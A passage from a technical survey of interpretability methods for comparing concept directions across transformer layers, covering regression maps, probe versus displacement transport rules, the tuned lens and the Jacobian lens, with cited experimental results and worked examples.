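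They found more linear structure than the skip connection alone would produce, but did not establish where it comes from.

### What a high score leaves out

Later measurements show how much of a good fit can come from the skip connection. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* reports a linearity score of about 0.99 between adjacent layers. The score dropped markedly when the map had to predict only what the layer adds. Each layer adds little compared with what is already in the stream, so the sum is easy to predict from the layer's input. If a layer's output is unrelated to its input and makes up 1% of the variance of the sum, the score is 0.99 even though the map predicts none of the layer's output.

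That score also pools all coordinates, so those with high variance get most of the weight. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) warns that a few outlier features can inflate such a score, and also reports the median $R^2$ over individual features. Pooled scores vary between models too. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) gives about 0.95 for the blocks of GPT-2, but 0.168 for the first block of Mistral 7B and 0.930 for the last.

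Over longer distances, the fit gets worse. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, fitted ridge maps with offsets on 500,000 tokens, between layers 6 apart in Pythia-1.4B and 4, 6 or 8 apart in Gemma-2-9B. The maps explained much of the later layer's variance, though in Gemma the share fell as the gap grew. Poduval and colleagues treat the remainder,

$$r = h_m - A h_l - b,$$

as the information that is new at the later layer. But what the intervening layers actually wrote is $s = (A - I)h_l + b + r$. The remainder leaves out everything they wrote that depends linearly on the earlier activation, so "new" here means "not linearly predictable".

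The part that a regression map fails to fit can affect the model's behaviour. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) approximates each layer's update with a function of the current token alone and finds that the error points in quite different directions from the update. Where linear maps fit well, the size of their error correlated at 0.80 with the change in the model's output. A map with an $R^2$ of 0.95 can therefore miss a part of the update that the output depends on.

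### How displacements and probes travel

If a displacement $v$ changes the earlier activation from $h$ to $h + v$, the mapped activation changes by

$$\bigl(A(h + v) + b\bigr) - \bigl(Ah + b\bigr) = Av .$$

The offset cancels, so a displacement moves forward by $A$.

A probe $w$ has to keep its score, as it does under a change of basis. The new score $w' \cdot (Ah + b)$ must equal $w \cdot h$ up to a constant, so

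$$w' = A^{-\top} w .$$

The two rules give the same result when $A$ is a rotation, but not when it stretches some coordinates more than others. Suppose the displacement $v$ and the probe $w$ are both $(1, 1)$, and $A$ stretches the first coordinate by a factor of 3. The displacement becomes $(3, 1)$ and the probe becomes $(1/3, 1)$. They are now 53 degrees apart, but the probe's score for the displacement is still 2. Mapping the probe by $A$ instead would raise that score to 10.

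The rules also agree with the usual recipe for a probe. If the later activations were exactly $Ah + b$, their within-class covariance would be $A\Sigma A^\top$, and the covariance-adjusted difference of means would be

$$(A \Sigma A^\top)^{-1} A v = A^{-\top}\,\Sigma^{-1} v .$$

This is the earlier probe moved by the probe rule.

In practice, inverting $A$ is risky because it greatly amplifies any direction that $A$ nearly discards. The usual alternative is to fit a second regression in the opposite direction, $h_l \approx B h_m + c$. Substituting it into the score gives

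$$w \cdot h_l \approx (B^\top w) \cdot h_m + w \cdot c,$$

so the probe becomes $B^\top w$. This is the same vector one would get by training a new linear probe at layer $m$ to predict the old probe's scores, with the same ridge penalty and no concept labels.

The reverse map $B$ is not the inverse of $A$ unless the prediction is perfect. Suppose the earlier activations have unit variance in two coordinates, and the intervening layers add unrelated content of variance 3 to the first. The forward map is the identity, so the inverse-transpose rule leaves the probe $(1, 1)$ unchanged. The reverse map multiplies the first coordinate by 1/4, because only a quarter of its variance in the later layer comes from the earlier activations. This turns the transported probe by 31 degrees, to $(0.25, 1)$. It is the better probe for the later layer because it relies less on the coordinate that now carries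 unrelated variation. But we can't tell from that turn whether the displacement has moved.

### Testing the two rules between models

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, state both rules for transfer between different models. The derivation does not depend on where the two sets of activations come from, so it also holds between layers of one model. Sadeghi and Becker credit the rules to Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), who moved whole sparse autoencoders between models in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. The reverse map transfers the weights that detect a feature, and the forward map transfers the directions that write it back. Chen and colleagues trained the two maps together, with a penalty for failing to invert each other, which brings $B^\top$ closer to $A^{-\top}$.

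Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps separately, by ridge regression on 12,800 neutral texts, between LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They then transferred directions for truthfulness and sentiment, sometimes deliberately using the wrong rule. The table gives the share of the target model's own performance that the transferred direction kept. Performance is measured for probes by how far the classification score (the area under the ROC curve) is above chance, and for displacements by the steering effect. A value of 1 means the transferred direction works as well as the target's own, and a negative value means it classifies worse than chance or steers the wrong way.

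| Direction and map | Into Gemma | Out of Gemma | LLaMA and Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, transposed reverse map (correct) | 0.86 to 0.91 | 0.89 to 0.91 | 0.81 to 0.91 |
| Probe, forward map (wrong) | −0.10 to 0.17 | 0.83 to 0.87 | 0.62 to 0.86 |
| Probe, rotation | 0.57 to 0.90 | 0.90 to 0.93 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| Displacement, forward map (correct) | 0.44 to 0.72 | 0.62 to 0.81 | 0.54 to 0.93 |
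| Displacement, transposed reverse map (wrong) | 0.21 to 0.32 | −0.13 to 0.07 | 0.39 to 0.85 |

The wrong rule did the most harm to probes mapped into Gemma and displacements mapped out of it. In both cases, the misused matrix is the map into Gemma. This map probably stretches a few directions far more than the rest, since Gemma's activations are much longer than those of the other two models and its mean differences lie mostly along directions that do not separate the classes. Between LLaMA and Qwen, the wrong rule sometimes did very little harm.

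Between layers of one model, $A$ contains the identity, so the two rules should give nearly the same result when the intervening layers add little to the stream. They should differ where a layer stretches the stream unevenly. One could check this at the fourth layer of Pythia 12B, where Belrose and colleagues found that two dimensions dominate the covariance.

In the same experiments, a low cosine after mapping did not mean that the vector had lost its function. For sentiment transferred into Gemma, the mapped displacement had a cosine of −0.17 (from LLaMA) or −0.02 (from Qwen) with Gemma's own, yet it steered Gemma about 70% as strongly. Cosines after mapping can also be high by chance. When Sadeghi and Becker recomputed the source displacement with scrambled labels, the 95th percentile of its cosine with the target's displacement was between 0.12 and 0.66, depending on the pair. The theoretical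 chance level for random vectors does not apply after a regression map, because the map's outputs tend toward certain directions whatever the input. A study of two layers therefore needs the same scrambled-label control.

### How much of the stream a linear map carries

Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, used regression maps to find which features at a later layer come linearly from an earlier one. They collected activations for 250,000 tokens from Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. For each pair of layers, they fitted a ridge regression map with an offset, then reduced it to rank $r$ by keeping only its $r$ largest singular values, so that a map of rank 100, for example, can pass on only 100 independent directions.

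Szablewski and Masiak scored the maps on particular features instead of on the whole activation. They compared $u \cdot h_m$ with its predicted value $u \cdot (Ah_l + b)$, where $u$ is the direction that a sparse autoencoder assigns to a feature at the later layer. For target layer 10, maps over 1 or 4 layers predicted a significant number of features with an $R^2$ above 0.95. The number fell over longer distances, and was generally lower in later layers even over short distances. They suggest that early layers have room to add features without removing old ones, while later layers replace them. They do not explain a result that doesn't fit this suggestion: for target layer 21, prediction was worst from 10 layers back and improved as the source moved still earlier.

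They used canonical correlations to estimate how many directions a linear map could carry between the layers. The first canonical correlation is the highest correlation between a linear score at the earlier layer and one at the later layer. Each subsequent one is the highest correlation between scores that are uncorrelated with those already chosen. In the coordinates defined by these scores, mapping a displacement forward by $A$ and back by $B$ multiplies its $i$-th component by $\rho_i^2$, where $\rho_i$ is the $i$-th canonical correlation. If every $\rho_i$ were 1, the two maps would be exact inverses.

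Szablewski and Masiak summarise the correlations as an effective dimension,

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \rho_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \rho_i^4}.$$

For target layer 10, this was 2,198 (95% of the stream's width) over 1 layer, 1,453 (63%) over 7 layers and 1,291 (56%) over 10. They interpret it as the size of the subspace that layers carry linearly.

The value of $d_{\text{eff}}$ depends on how evenly the correlations are spread, not how strong they are. If 1,000 of them were 1 and the rest 0, $d_{\text{eff}}$ would be 1,000, as intended. But if all 2,304 had $\rho_i^2 = 0.1$, it would be 2,304, even though the map would explain only a tenth of the variance in any direction. The decline with distance shows that linear predictability becomes concentrated in fewer directions. Checking whether a given concept's direction is among them still requires the $R^2$ along that direction.

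As a causal check, Szablewski and Masiak replaced the real activation at the later layer with the map's prediction and ran the rest of the model. They compared the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, with the rise from setting the activation to zero. When they replaced 5 of 256 positions, a map spanning 10 layers raised perplexity 7.1% as much as zeroing did, and maps spanning fewer than 5 layers raised it less than 1.2% as much. When they replaced all positions, the figure rose to at most 13.5%.

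So the linearly predictable part of an activation is enough to keep the model mostly working. Zeroing is an extreme comparison, however, and inserting the layer's average activation would have been a harder baseline to beat. The test also replaces whole activations from ordinary text, so it does not show that adding a displacement $v$ at the earlier layer would produce $Av$ at the later one.

### A linear operator for task vectors

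Yang and colleagues fitted a map to the effects of added vectors directly. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025), they trained task vectors, which make a model perform a task without the usual examples in the prompt. Each was a single vector $\theta_l$, added to the last token's activation at layer $l$ and adjusted by gradient descent until the model gave correct answers. They then fitted a matrix $W_l$ to predict how the vector changes the final activation:

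$$W_l\,\theta_l \approx h_L^{\text{with}} - h_L^{\text{without}} .$$

A single vector would determine $W_l$ along only one direction, so they also injected many noisy copies of it. $W_l$ is therefore a regression map for displacements, fitted on interventions instead of ordinary text.

Yang and colleagues tested $W_l$ in Llama 3.1 8B on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Let $u$ be the sum of the unembedding rows for the two label words, so that its dot product with the final activation gives their combined score. Because $W_l$ approximately maps layer-$l$ activations to final ones, the dot product of $W_l^\top u$ with the layer-$l$ activation gives approximately the same score. They scaled $W_l^\top u$ to the length of the original task vector and injected it at layer $l$. At most layers it matched the original's accuracy, so the linear map captured most of what the later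 layers do with such a vector.

Next they factored the matrix as $W_l = Q_l P_l$, with $Q_l$ orthogonal and $P_l$ a pure stretch. Task vectors from early layers decode to unrelated words when the unembedding is applied directly, but to words for the task when they are first multiplied by $Q_l$ alone. Vectors from late layers decode to words for the task without rotation. For these layers, $Q_l$ approaches the identity and most of the effect of $W_l$ comes from $P_l$.

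Part of this pattern would appear in any residual network, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that early and late layers hold the same task vector in different orientations. As $l$ approaches the final layer, fewer layers remain to change the vector, so $W_l$ has to approach the identity. Training also selected each vector for its effect on the label words, so an accurate map to the final layer has to send it towards them. The result does show that the rotation alone, without the stretch, produces much of this shift towards the label words.

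Yang and colleagues traced much of the vectors' effect to later attention heads, which read the injected vector and write a different one in response. The matrix $W_l$ summarises that computation, so the rotation is more than a change of coordinates.

### Correlation and intervention

A map fitted on ordinary text describes which activations occur together, but not necessarily what happens when someone changes one of them. Suppose a token's activation at layer 10 records that the token is formal, and an attention head at layer 15 copies in the formality of earlier tokens. Because formal tokens tend to come in formal texts, the regression learns to predict the head's output from formality at layer 10. But adding the formality displacement at this one token would not change the earlier tokens, so the head would write nothing extra.

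Whether this is a fault depends on how the map is used. A difference of class means compares whole texts, so at layer 20 it includes what the head copied, and the regression map correctly predicts this. But for steering at a single position, the map predicts an effect that will not occur.

A derivative measures the effect of an intervention more directly. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, estimated a matrix for each layer of GPT-2 that describes how a small change to the last token's activation passes through that layer for a given prompt, with the other tokens held fixed. They reduced these matrices to 32 dimensions, one of which was always the concept direction, and used them to predict how much adding the concept's displacement before each layer would shift the concept's final score.

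In GPT-2-large, the predicted and measured effects ranked the layers almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.99 or 1.00 for every concept shown. In the smallest GPT-2, the average correlation was about 0.77. Each matrix applies to one prompt, whereas a regression map has to work for all texts. The good fit is therefore evidence of linear behaviour around a given activation, but weaker evidence for a single global map.

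### Concepts in low-variance directions

The ridge penalty shrinks the map most in directions where activations vary least, and a concept that is rare in the fitting text may lie in one of these directions. This shrinkage can rotate a displacement even when the two layers are identical. Suppose the variance is 1 in one coordinate and 0.01 in another, and the penalty is $\alpha = 0.1$. The correct map is the identity, but the fitted map multiplies each coordinate by its variance divided by the variance plus $\alpha$, which gives factors of 0.91 and 0.09. It therefore rotates the displacement $(1, 1)$ by 39 degrees.

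In a residual network, one remedy is to penalise $\lVert A - I \rVert_F^2$ instead of $\lVert A \rVert_F^2$. The map then leaves directions with too little data nearly unchanged, as direct comparison would, instead of shrinking them toward zero. In the example, the fitted map would be exactly the identity.

Choosing $\alpha$ by overall prediction error doesn't protect such directions, because they contribute little to that error. They can still strongly affect the model's predictions. *Variance Is Not Importance* reports that 8 dimensions held 95% of the variance in a model of width 768, but keeping only those 8 raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441.

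A map that fits neutral text well can also fit poorly on the texts that define the concept. Sadeghi and Becker's maps had an $R^2$ of 0.48 to 0.70 on held-out neutral text but 0.13 to 0.47 on the texts for truthfulness and sentiment. The loss may be smaller within one model. When Yom Din and colleagues swapped maps fitted on Wikipedia with maps fitted on news, GPT-2's prediction accuracy fell by 5.5% to 8%, and BERT's hardly changed. The relevant check is how well the map predicts the later activation's component along the concept direction, on labelled examples that were not used to fit it.

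### When the map absorbs the computation

A regression map can fit perfectly even when a concept's direction is not stable across layers. In the earlier example, a layer between 10 and 20 reads a concept along $v$ and writes twice as much along $u$. The fitted map sends $v$ to $v + 2u$, so the mapped displacement agrees with the one measured at layer 20, although the model has added a representation of the concept that did not exist at layer 10. Agreement after mapping shows that the later direction is linearly predictable from the earlier one, which is weaker than showing that the two are the same.

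The later vector may not represent the original concept. *Steering Awareness* (2025), a study of whether models can detect steering, fits an affine map from injected concept vectors to the changes they cause at layer 41. Fitted on 140 concepts, the map predicted the changes for held-out concepts with a cosine similarity of 0.85. Rescaling the injected vector, which is equivalent to direct comparison, gave 0.44. Judged by the fitted map, the directions look stable, but for anger, the mapped vector suppresses the concept itself and strongly promotes the tokens "Yes" and "detect", which the model uses to report the injection.

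## Aligning layers through the model's output: tuned lens and Jacobian lens

Rotations and regression maps are fitted to reproduce all of a later layer's activations, including parts that hardly affect the output. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens (J-lens) instead map each layer's activations to the final layer, so one can compare displacements from layers 10 and 20 by their effects on the model's predictions.

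### How the tuned lens learns its translators

Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens because the logit lens, which decodes an intermediate activation as if it were the final one, systematically favours some tokens over others. To measure this bias, they averaged each token's probability over many texts, under the lens and under the full model, and took the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of averages. This divergence, which is 0 when the averages match, was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. At 4 bits, the lens gives tokens, on a geometric average, a sixteenth of the probability that the full model gives them. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

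Such a bias need not mean that any direction has changed, since leaving out a constant that later layers add to every activation would also cause it. Belrose and colleagues therefore add a learned constant $b_l$ first, and then a matrix $A_l$ to correct for the drift in covariance between layers. Together these form the translator for layer $l$:

$$q_l = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(A_l h_l + b_l)\bigr).$$

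Training leaves the model's own weights alone and adjusts the translator to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, q_l)\bigr],$$

where $p$ is the model's actual next-token distribution. The model's output serves as the target, so the text needs no labels. Each translator starts as the identity, and training applies a weight decay of $10^{-3}$, a steady pull towards small weights. It runs for 250 steps of $2^{18}$ tokens, or about 66 million tokens in total.

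A translator trained at one layer often works at another. Belrose and colleagues swapped translators between layers of Pythia 12B and measured how much the prediction loss rose. The increase was small overall and smallest between nearby layers. It was also smaller between layers with more similar covariance matrices (rank correlation −0.78). Moving a translator from a layer with the two outlier dimensions to a layer without them raised the loss more than moving one in the opposite direction.

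This mildly supports direct comparison, since a map that works at two layers must decode both in roughly the same way. But neighbouring layers of a residual network hold nearly the same activations, so almost any reasonable map would transfer between them. Distance alone could also produce much of the correlation, since covariance similarity falls and the penalty rises as layers get further apart.

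### Directions that the loss leaves free

The training loss depends on an error in the translated vector only through the error $\delta$ that it causes in the token scores. For small errors,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i\,(\delta_i - \bar\delta)^2, \qquad \bar\delta = \sum_i p_i\,\delta_i,$$

which is half the variance of the error across tokens, with each token weighted by its probability. An error of 1 in the score of a token with probability 0.5 costs about 0.12 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). The same error for a token with probability 0.001 costs about 0.0007. The final normalisation hides a further kind of error, because it removes the translated vector's length.

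Training therefore hardly changes the translator along output directions that seldom affect a likely token. If $u$ is such a direction, the component of $A_l v$ along $u$ stays close to its starting value of $u \cdot v$, which is what direct comparison would give. Along these directions, weight decay influences the translator more than the data does, pulling it towards the identity if the code stores only the deviation from the identity, and towards zero if the code stores the whole matrix.

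Suppose, for example, that the output depends on only the first of two coordinates, and that the later layers flip the sign of the second. These layers turn the displacement $(1, 1)$ into $(1, -1)$. Learning the flip wouldn't reduce the loss, so the translator still returns $(1, 1)$. The lens predicts the output perfectly, but the cosine between the translated displacement and the real one is 0.

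The cosine between two translated displacements can therefore depend on how training was initialized. Comparing their effects on the token scores is safer. One multiplies each translated displacement by $W_U$, subtracts the average over tokens, and takes the cosine of the two results. Directions that did not affect the loss contribute little to these scores, particularly if one also weights tokens by how often the model predicts them.

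Directions in which the *input* activations hardly vary have the same problem, since they provide little signal for adjusting the matching columns of $A_l$. Because $A_l$ starts at the identity, the result stays close to direct comparison when there isn't enough data, much as it does in a regression map with a penalty on $A - I$.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, derives the map without any training. A Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of one vector with respect to another. The J-lens averages the Jacobians of the final residual stream with respect to layer $l$:

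$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right].$$

The average runs over the position $t$ where the change occurs, the positions $t' \ge t$ where it has an effect, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, sampled from text like the model's pretraining data. Decoding works as in the logit lens, with $J_l h_l$ in place of $h_l$.

The role of the skip connection is easiest to see when $t' = t$. A token's vector can influence its own later values only through its own position, because attention never passes information backwards. The chain rule therefore gives

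$$\frac{\partial h_{L,t}}{\partial h_{l,t}} = (I + D_{L-1})\cdots(I + D_{l+1})(I + D_l),$$

where $D_k$ is the derivative of layer $k$'s output with respect to its input at that position. Multiplying this out gives the identity, which is the skip path, plus terms for what later layers write in response to the change. The logit lens keeps only the identity, so it is the special case $J_l = I$. For $t' > t$ there is no skip path, and a change can reach the later token only through attention.

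The J-lens and the logit lens agree closely in the last several layers and diverge earlier. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the divergence to changes in representation across layers, which only the J-lens corrects for. However, much of the J-lens's advantage may come from including later tokens. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, an outside assessment invited by Anthropic, points out that versions of the J-lens restricted to a single token position only slightly outperform the logit lens. For example, after "Michael Jordan", a model may already represent "basketball" for use several words later. The logit lens is used to read out the next token, so it can miss "basketball" even if the concept's direction is the same in every layer.

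According to the review, Gurnee and colleagues still found that the single-position version worked better in practice at earlier layers. Even so, a poor readout from the logit lens is weak evidence that two layers use different coordinates.

### Does the tuned lens skip ahead?

Gurnee and colleagues object that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output and miss the model's intermediate computations. In one of their prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering "red" required first identifying Mars from a description. In the layers where the J-lens gave readable output, its top token was first "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens's top token was already "red" 38% of the way through the model and stayed "red" after that, with "Mars" appearing only at lower ranks.

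They tested this on six sets of prompts, each requiring a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered these concepts best in all six sets, though only modestly better than the logit lens in two of them. The tuned lens came last. On the multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output distribution about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction did.

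This happens because a translator is trained to predict the model's output, so it can use anything at layer $l$ that helps, even if the model has yet to compute that output. The review contrasts this with a derivative, which measures what the model would become more likely to write if a concept were slightly stronger, and so leaves out things that only tend to accompany the concept.

Defenders of the tuned lens can reply that it is the best of the three lenses at what Belrose and colleagues designed it to do, which is to recover the prediction implicit at each layer. In Gurnee and colleagues' own tests, its readouts were the closest to the model's next-token distribution at every depth, while the J-lens was worse than the logit lens through most of the network. Defenders can also argue that the six sets of prompts favour a lens that does not focus on the next token. In the two sets where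 the tuned lens recovered almost nothing, Gurnee and colleagues took the readout at a full stop or a line break, where the next token carries little information.

Causal evidence also supports the tuned lens. Belrose and colleagues searched layer 18 of Pythia 410M for the directions with the most influence on the lens, then erased each one from the model's activations. A direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that influenced the lens also influenced the model. In Pythia 160M, they replaced the activations' values along groups of such directions with values from other texts. The resulting changes in the model's output were closer to the changes in the tuned lens's predictions than to the changes in the logit lens's predictions.

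These experiments show that the tuned lens uses directions the model also uses. They don't address the criticism about intermediate concepts, because Belrose and colleagues did not test for any and could not compare the tuned lens with the J-lens, which did not yet exist.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's vectors for tokens had a cosine of about 0.9 with the logit lens's. When they removed the learned constant $b_l$, the two lenses gave almost the same readouts, so nearly all of the tuned lens's improvement at these depths comes from that constant. It cancels when we compare displacements, such as concept directions. The remaining matrix $A_l$ is close to the identity, so comparing early layers through the tuned lens is almost the same as comparing them directly, and agreement between the two methods shouldn't count as independent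 evidence that a direction is stable.

The J-lens may be less useful on small models. The post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens scored worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. Both lenses were biased towards frequent tokens, which considerably affected their absolute scores, but the ranking held after a correction for this bias.

### Carrying displacements to the final layer

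To compare a concept at layers 10 and 20, one estimates $v_{10}$ and $v_{20}$ from the same examples, maps each to the final layer and takes

$$\cos(J_{10}v_{10},\; J_{20}v_{20}),$$

or the same expression with $A_{10}$ and $A_{20}$. For a single prompt, the chain rule explains what this measures. If $v_{20}$ is exactly what the intervening layers turn $v_{10}$ into, both displacements have the same effect on the final state, and the cosine is 1.

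Averaging breaks this equality, because the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages. In a simple example, one stretch of layers runs from layer 10 to 20 and another from layer 20 to the end. Both stretches double the first coordinate in half of all contexts and set it to zero in the other half, and they always leave the second coordinate unchanged. The displacement $(1, 1)$ at layer 10 then becomes $(1, 1)$ on average at layer 20, and $J_{20}$ is the identity. But $J_{10}$ doubles the first coordinate, because the two stretches together multiply it by 4 in half of the contexts and by 0 in the rest. The mapped displacements are therefore $(2, 1)$ from layer 10 and $(1, 1)$ from layer 20, which are 18 degrees apart even though the layer-20 displacement is exactly the average effect of the layer-10 displacement.

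The J-lens also follows a change at one position at a time, so $J_{10}v_{10}$ leaves out what attention copies in from other tokens, which $v_{20}$ includes. Averaging displacements over all the tokens of a response does not fix this, because the Jacobians still come from separate changes at single positions.

As with a regression map, directions from two layers can agree after mapping even though the model has changed the direction it uses for the concept. If a layer between 10 and 20 reads a concept along $v$, writes it along an orthogonal direction $u$ and erases the original, direct comparison gives a cosine of 0, while the J-lens maps both displacements to $u$ and gives a cosine of 1.

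A low cosine can also occur because the map fails. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, studied Ouro-2.6B, a model that runs its input through the same 48 layers four times. They gave it a riddle about the currency of a country shaped like a boot and checked that it represented "Italy" in the middle layers of two successive passes. The average Jacobian between those layers did not carry the concept from one pass to the next. In Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer, the average Jacobian did carry "Italy" across 39 layers.

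This is the opposite of what the map's overall accuracy would lead one to expect. The mapped activation had a cosine of 0.31 to 0.45 with the real one in Ouro, against 0.19 in Qwen. Wang and Reid attribute the failure to Ouro's training, which makes the model produce a usable prediction at the end of every pass. In their account, each pass converts its results into a token-like form, and the next pass converts them back nonlinearly, which an averaged linear map cannot capture.

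### Pulling an output direction back

One can also start with a direction $w$ at the output, such as a token's row in the unembedding matrix or the difference between the rows for "formal" and "informal". Because $w \cdot (J_l h_l) = (J_l^\top w) \cdot h_l$, the corresponding direction at layer $l$ is $J_l^\top w$, or $A_l^\top w$ with the tuned lens. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), which applies the J-lens to the Mamba family, includes the final normalisation's learned rescaling in $w$ when the model has one.

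As Murphy and Brostow point out, these vectors are probes, so the right comparison is with a trained probe at the same layer, not with a difference of class means.

Mapping forward and pulling back can give different results for the same two layers. Suppose again that a layer between 10 and 20 reads a concept along $v$ and writes twice as much along $u$, but this time leaves the original in place. The displacement is $v$ at layer 10 and $v + 2u$ at layer 20. If later layers change nothing, both reach the output as $v + 2u$, so their cosine there is 1. But pulling $u$ back from the output gives $u$ at layer 20 and $u + 2v$ at layer 10, which have a cosine of 0.45. These two directions differ, even though both come from the same output direction, because a change along $v$ at layer 10 also affects the output along $u$.

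No published work appears to report cosines between J-lens vectors at two intermediate layers. However, a comparison with the logit lens amounts to a comparison with the last layer, because the Jacobian there is the identity and a token's J-lens vector is simply its unembedding row. Gurnee and colleagues' cosines between the two lenses, averaged over the vocabulary, can therefore be read as cosines across depth in Sonnet 4.5:

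| Depth | Cosine with the output direction |
|---|---|
| 0 to 33% | Close to 0 |
| About 38 to 58% | Rises from near 0 to about 0.7 |
| Last few layers | Approaches 1 |

Gurnee and colleagues attribute the low cosines in the early layers to $J_l$, which sends almost everything into a small subspace there. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has a cosine of at most about 0.16 with any vector in a given 100-dimensional subspace. The cosines would therefore be low even if the residual stream did not rotate, so they don't show that token directions turn by about 90 degrees between the early layers and the output.

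Near the output, the skip path has the opposite effect. A model card on Hugging Face, *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, warns against comparing raw cosines between rows of $J$, because the residual stream's contribution dominates them. Suppose pulling $w$ back to each of two layers gives $w$ plus a different vector half as long, with $w$ and the two added vectors mutually orthogonal. The cosine between the results is 0.8, even though the added vectors, which come from later computation, have nothing in common. Subtracting the skip path's share, $w$, from each result before taking the cosine leaves only those added vectors to compare.

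Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens vectors of different layers with CKA. They found one block of similar layers in roughly the first third of the model, a long middle block and a short final one. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) found a similar split between early and late layers in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model for text and images. The split was visible with a Jacobian from a single prompt, and 100 prompts gave nearly the same result as 1,000. Because CKA ignores rotations, a high value inside a block does not show whether the tokens' directions stay fixed across its layers.

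### What the average keeps

The Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt, and the J-lens keeps only what the prompts have in common. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, make this precise by splitting the length of a mapped unit vector into three factors:

$$\lVert J_l v \rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

Here $a(v)$ is the average size of $v$'s effect on the final state. The factor $\rho_\tau$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how consistent the effect is across later token positions, and $\rho_c$ does the same across contexts. A direction whose effect always has size 1 but reverses sign in a quarter of contexts has $\rho_c = 0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$, so the J-lens ranks it below a direction with a steady effect of size 0.6.

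Truthfulness might well be a concept of the first sort. A statement being true should push the answer towards "yes" for one question and towards "no" for another. The effects could be large in every prompt and still mostly cancel in $J_l v$, leaving a short vector whose direction depends on noise and on the mix of prompts. A low cosine between two such vectors would be weak evidence about the concept. To check for this, one can compute the effect of $v$ for each prompt and look at the spread before averaging.

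So far, the theory has been tested directly only on simple tasks. Ostrow and colleagues trained small transformers to predict sequences from a process with known hidden states, and varied how long each state lasted and how quickly it cycled. The J-lens responded as the formula predicts. They also prove that a direction's rank in the average Jacobian does not limit how small or large its share of the activation variance can be.

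Cancellation gets worse as the distance between layers grows. Wang and Reid measured the size of the average Jacobian on a scale where the identity is 1. Over the 39 layers in Qwen3.6-27B, it was 0.46, and the mapped activation gave the model's top token only 2% of the time. "Italy" was preserved because it lay along one of the few directions on which the Jacobians acted similarly across prompts. A test of the whole map therefore does not show whether it works for a particular concept.

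The surviving directions also affect cosines between pulled-back vectors. If $J_l$ has singular values $\sigma_i$, with input directions $r_i$ and output directions $s_i$, then

$$J_l^\top w = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(s_i \cdot w)\,r_i,$$

so the largest singular values dominate the result for every token. In two dimensions with singular values 10 and 1, the orthogonal output directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ pull back to $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$, whose cosine is 0.98. If two layers share their leading input direction, nearly any token will look stable between them. The cosine for "formal" is informative only beside the cosines for unrelated tokens, including those between one token at layer 10 and another at layer 20.

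### How far the Jacobian differs from a regression

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, argue that the J-lens approximates the best linear predictor of the model's future final states. They rely on Stein's lemma. If $h$ has a Gaussian distribution and $f$ is a smooth function of it, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] = \mathrm{Cov}(f, h)\,\Sigma^{-1},$$

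where the right-hand side is the regression map from $h$ to $f(h)$. If this held in practice, the choice between a J-lens and a regression to the final layer would make no difference, and the objection that regression is merely correlational would apply to both.

Ostrow and colleagues reply that activations are far from Gaussian, with outlier features and occasional enormous values. Without a Gaussian distribution, the average derivative and the regression slope can differ greatly, even in one dimension. For $f(h) = h^3$ and a standard Gaussian $h$, both are 3. If $h$ is instead very close to 1 or −1, with equal probability, the average derivative is still about 3 but the slope is about 1.

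The lemma also assumes that the final state is a function of $h_{l,t}$ alone. In a transformer, the final state also depends on other tokens, so the two maps can differ even when activations are Gaussian. Suppose the final state is $h + g$, where $g$ comes from another token, both have unit variance and their correlation is 0.5. The derivative with respect to $h$ is 1, but regression on $h$ gives a coefficient of 1.5 because $h$ helps to predict $g$. The two maps should therefore differ most for concepts that nearby tokens share, such as formality.

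Yan and colleagues found that the error of the linear approximation in Qwen3-8B shrinks as the source layer approaches the output. They also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total size of the Jacobians. Averaging over only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest Jacobians improved the readouts, which suggests that the rest mainly add noise. The choice of positions therefore also needs to stay the same when comparing a concept direction between layers.

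### Early layers, large changes and concepts without a token

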